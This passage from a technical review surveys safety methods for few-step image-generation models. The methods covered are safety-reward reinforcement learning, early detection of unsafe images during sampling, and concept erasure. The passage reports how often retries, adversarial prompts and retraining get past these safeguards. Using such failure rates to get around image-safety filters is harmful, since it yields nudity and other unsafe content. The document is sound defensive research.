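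For SD3.5 Turbo, Replicate's *stable diffusion 3.5 large turbo* page lists filtered training data, structured evaluations and red teaming, mostly in English. It advises developers to run their own tests and add their own protections. Replicate's *stable diffusion 3.5 large* page describes the teacher in the same words. But Turbo produced more nudity than its teacher in Ziv and Sharif's tests, so developers can't infer from the shared wording that the two models behave alike. Filtering the data evidently left both models able to draw nudity.

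Companies that distribute someone else's model pass some of the responsibility for safety to its users. On its page for the distilled Black Forest Labs model FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, NVIDIA tells users to add content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls. A business that builds a service on the model can follow this advice, but a person who wants unsafe images has no reason to. Published data on how often distilled releases produce unsafe images seem to come only from outside researchers.

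### Training with a safety reward

Erasure removes a named concept. A developer can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model draws images, a score rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring images more likely. *SafeDiffusion-R1* does this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several images of the same prompt. The training weight of image i is its advantage:

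A_i = (r_i − average reward for the prompt) / standard deviation of the rewards

An ordinary reward for matching the prompt would teach the model to draw nudity whenever a prompt asks for it. *SafeDiffusion-R1* therefore changes the text that the image has to match. It uses the text and image encoders of HPSv2, the preference score, and computes a safe direction v_safe as the average embedding of safe descriptions minus that of unsafe ones, scaled to length 1. If a prompt's embedding z_T points away from v_safe, the reward for an image with embedding z_I becomes

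r = z_I · z′_T, where z′_T = (z_T + α · v_safe) / ‖z_T + α · v_safe‖

with α = 0.5. For all other prompts, r = z_I · z_T.

In the beach example, suppose a risky prompt has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), where the second number is nudity, and v_safe is (0, −1). Without the change, a nude image that matches the prompt exactly scores 1 and a clothed beach image at (1, 0) scores 0.8. With the change, the nude image scores 0.87 and the clothed one 0.99, so training favours the clothed image while still rewarding the beach. For a much more explicit prompt, at (0.28, 0.96), a matching nude image would still score 0.97 and the clothed one only 0.52, so the strength α has to suit the prompts.

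The developers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 nudity prompts and 7,100 harmless ones about objects, colours and positions. They then tested two versions on I2P, one that computed the direction from both safe and unsafe descriptions and one that used only unsafe descriptions.

| Model | NudeNet detections | Inappropriate images, all categories | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 48.9% | 37.4 |
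| Safe and unsafe descriptions | 31 | 18.1% | 52.3 |
| Unsafe descriptions only | 15 | 33.4% | 48.5 |

The abstract reports 15 detections and 18% together, but no single version achieved both. The version with safe descriptions is more useful because it also cut the rate of violent images from 46% to 17%, even though its unsafe training prompts were about nudity. Its score on GenEval, which tests object placement and counting, rose from 42% to 48%. Part of that gain comes from training on similar prompts, since training on nudity prompts alone gave 44%. The worse FID is a real drawback, although the developers attribute it to training on generated images rather than to visible damage.

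A safety reward also has to reward image quality, because a model can avoid nudity by drawing bad pictures. When the developers simply penalised images for matching unsafe text, the average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID worsened from 91 to 167. Their steering reward lowered the unsafe score to 0.002 with an FID of 99.

All of this was done at 50 steps, and the method doesn't transfer directly to a few-step student. GRPO has to compute how likely the old and new models are to take the same sampling step. A many-step sampler can add random noise at each step, which gives every possible result a probability. Many few-step students produce a single fixed result instead, so GRPO has no such probabilities to compare.

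Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *FLOW-MAP GRPO*, restore the randomness without adding many small steps. In one version, the student first predicts the finished image x̄ and then mixes it with fresh noise ξ to reach the next noise level s:

z_s = (1 − s) · x̄ + s · ξ

Given x̄, the next latent now follows a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and spread, so GRPO can compute the probabilities it needs. Another version, for students that can jump between any two noise levels, adds a little noise and corrects the latent to compensate. In an ImageNet test, training with this correction improved FID from 25.4 to 16.7, while training without it worsened FID to 70.1.

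They applied the method to two students of FLUX.1-lite, MeanFlow and a consistency model called sCM, and trained both with five sampling steps.

| Reward used in training | MeanFlow before | MeanFlow after | sCM before | sCM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of text in the image | 35% | 85% | 49% | 89% |
| GenEval | 50% | 85% | 45% | 80% |

The gains persisted at all the other step counts tested. Reinforcement learning can therefore greatly change what a few-step model generates, and the reward doesn't need a gradient, so a detector's yes-or-no output would be enough. But none of the rewards concerned safety. Neither *SafeDiffusion-R1* nor Flow-Map GRPO has a safety test on a few-step model, because *SafeDiffusion-R1* used no such model and Flow-Map GRPO measured only text, composition and human preference.

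The closest evidence comes from Patel and colleagues, whose preference training cut nudity detections on four-step SD-Turbo by more than 90%. A direct test of Flow-Map GRPO would be easy to set up, because VESFlow already reports unsafe rates for a MeanFlow student of FLUX.1-lite. If training with a safety reward came close to VESFlow's 15% unsafe rate on the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts, developers could train safety into the weights instead of applying VESFlow during sampling.

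Such a test would have to measure image quality, because training MeanFlow on GenEval lowered its score on DeQA, a separate quality measure, from 4.17 to 3.21. Li and colleagues also keep the last step fixed and leave it out of the probability calculation, but a one-step model has only that step. A developer would therefore have to train with more steps and check that the result carries over to one-step generation.

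### Checking images during or after sampling

If a hosted service can stop unsafe images from reaching the user, it doesn't have to prevent the model from generating them. Most services would check the finished image. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks earlier, so the service can abandon an unsafe image without doing the full computation.

FlowGuard works on the noisy latent in four steps:

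1. It turns the latent into a rough picture with a linear formula, Wz + b, instead of the model's full decoder. Fitting the formula takes as few as 100 pairs of latents and images.
2. It removes fine detail with a low-pass filter, because much of that detail is noise.
3. A classifier estimates the probability that the final image will be unsafe.
4. If the probability reaches the threshold, normally 0.5, sampling stops.

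The classifier learned first from late, fairly clean steps and then from noisier ones. Each new model needs its own linear formula but not a new classifier. At step 20 of 50, accuracy was 86% to 91% on the five models that supplied training images and 74% to 89% on four others. The classifier missed about a third of the unsafe images from SDXL and SD3.5, two of the four. Ordinary image classifiers did far worse on the same noisy images, and one flagged every image.

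Stopping at step 20 skips 60% of the sampling steps. On the undistilled FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, which takes about 17 seconds per image, this would save roughly ten seconds for each unsafe request. The distilled version takes about 1.2 seconds for four steps, so stopping after the first step would save less than one second. A one-step model can't be stopped early because its first step produces the finished image.

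Waiting also makes the check more accurate. FlowGuard averaged 85% accuracy across the nine models at step 20, and in an ablation it reached about 94% at the end of the run. With 50 steps, a service has to choose between checking early to save computation and waiting for better accuracy, but with four steps, waiting for the finished image takes almost no extra computation.

A service could still try to check after the first of four steps. The student's estimate x̄ of the finished image would be a better input than the noisy latent. It requires no extra pass and would be much clearer, since the latent is about three-quarters noise on an even schedule. Yang and colleagues didn't test this or any other few-step setting, and their classifier would probably need retraining on such estimates.

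FlowGuard's linear formula may be its most useful part for fast models. It cut the time for turning latents into pictures from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 seconds and peak memory by more than 97%. A service could use it to check the final latent and skip the full decoder for unsafe images. Safe images would still need the full decoder, so the saving depends on how many requests are unsafe.

### How well weight-level safety holds up

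Erasure is the better-tested way to put safety into the weights of few-step models, and DICE gives the best published figures for FLUX.1 [schnell]. On the explicit NSFW-1k prompts, Ziv and Sharif found nudity in 4.6% of images after DICE when they generated one image per prompt. But users can try again, and with five images per prompt, at least one contained nudity for 17.0% of prompts.

DICE looks less effective against persistent users. It cut the number of unsafe images by 81%, but cut the number of prompts that gave at least one unsafe image in five tries by only 67%. If failures were independent, about 21% of prompts would give at least one unsafe image in five tries, so the remaining failures are only slightly concentrated in particular prompts. Blocking a short list of bad prompts wouldn't remove most of these failures. The broader SD-Checker still flagged at least one image for 57%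 of prompts, down from 80%.

Fast models also make retrying easy. Generating five images at four steps each takes 20 passes through the network, fewer than one image from FLUX.1 [dev] at its default 50 steps. A hosted service can limit attempts or suspend an account after repeated unsafe requests. Erasure matters most when someone runs the weights at home, but it has the least support from other safeguards there because these limits don't apply.

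Adversarial prompts still succeed against DICE in 12% to 50% of cases, compared with 73% to 94% on the unprotected models.

Most of these tests also assume an attacker who controls only the prompt, as a customer of a hosted service does. A person with the weights can also retrain the model. ReFlux, the only retraining attack that Ziv and Sharif tried, failed on few-step models, but that is weak evidence about what a determined user could do with more data or a different method. Filtering the training data has a similar limit, because a user can supply the missing images. Putting safety into the weights therefore makes it harder to get unsafe images from a downloaded model, but it doesn't give the maker lasting control over how people use it.

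### The comparisons nobody has run

Nobody has tested DICE and SHIFT on the same prompts, although both have results on FLUX.1 [schnell] at four steps. Both studies also tested the same three older erasure methods, which allows a rough indirect comparison. The table shows how much nudity each method removed.

| Method | I2P, Konovalova and colleagues | NSFW-1k, Ziv and Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 30% | 24% |
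| UCE | 41% | 22% |
| EraseAnything | 33% | 32% |
| SHIFT | 83% | Not tested |
| DICE | Not tested | 81% |

Both newer methods perform much better than the older ones and similarly to each other, but the two studies set different NudeNet thresholds, and Konovalova and colleagues counted body parts while Ziv and Sharif counted images. Ziv and Sharif's own I2P test shows a 70% reduction for DICE. This might suggest SHIFT is stronger on milder prompts, but a gap of this size is hard to interpret when the measures differ.

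A fair comparison would run SHIFT and DICE on NSFW-1k and I2P with the same seeds, resolution and detectors, and generate five images per prompt. It should also include prompts optimised separately against each method, since a prompt that bypasses one may not bypass the other. SHIFT has no published results on optimised prompts to compare with DICE's 12% to 50%.

The two methods might also work well together on a hosted service. SHIFT's direction depends on how the model responds to the word "nudity". DICE trains the model to respond less to "nude", so a direction computed after that training might be too weak to use. An operator could instead compute the direction on the original model and apply it to the DICE-trained one. SHIFT's directions transfer between [schnell] and [dev], which suggests this could work, but no one has published a test.

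For hosted services, these methods also need to be compared with a simpler baseline that runs a good classifier on the unprotected model's finished images and generates a new image whenever the classifier flags one. If this matched DICE or SHIFT on both safety and the share of requests that end in a usable image, a host would have little reason to change the weights. Human labels or a separate detector would have to judge the results, because the filter would always get a perfect safety score from its own classifier.
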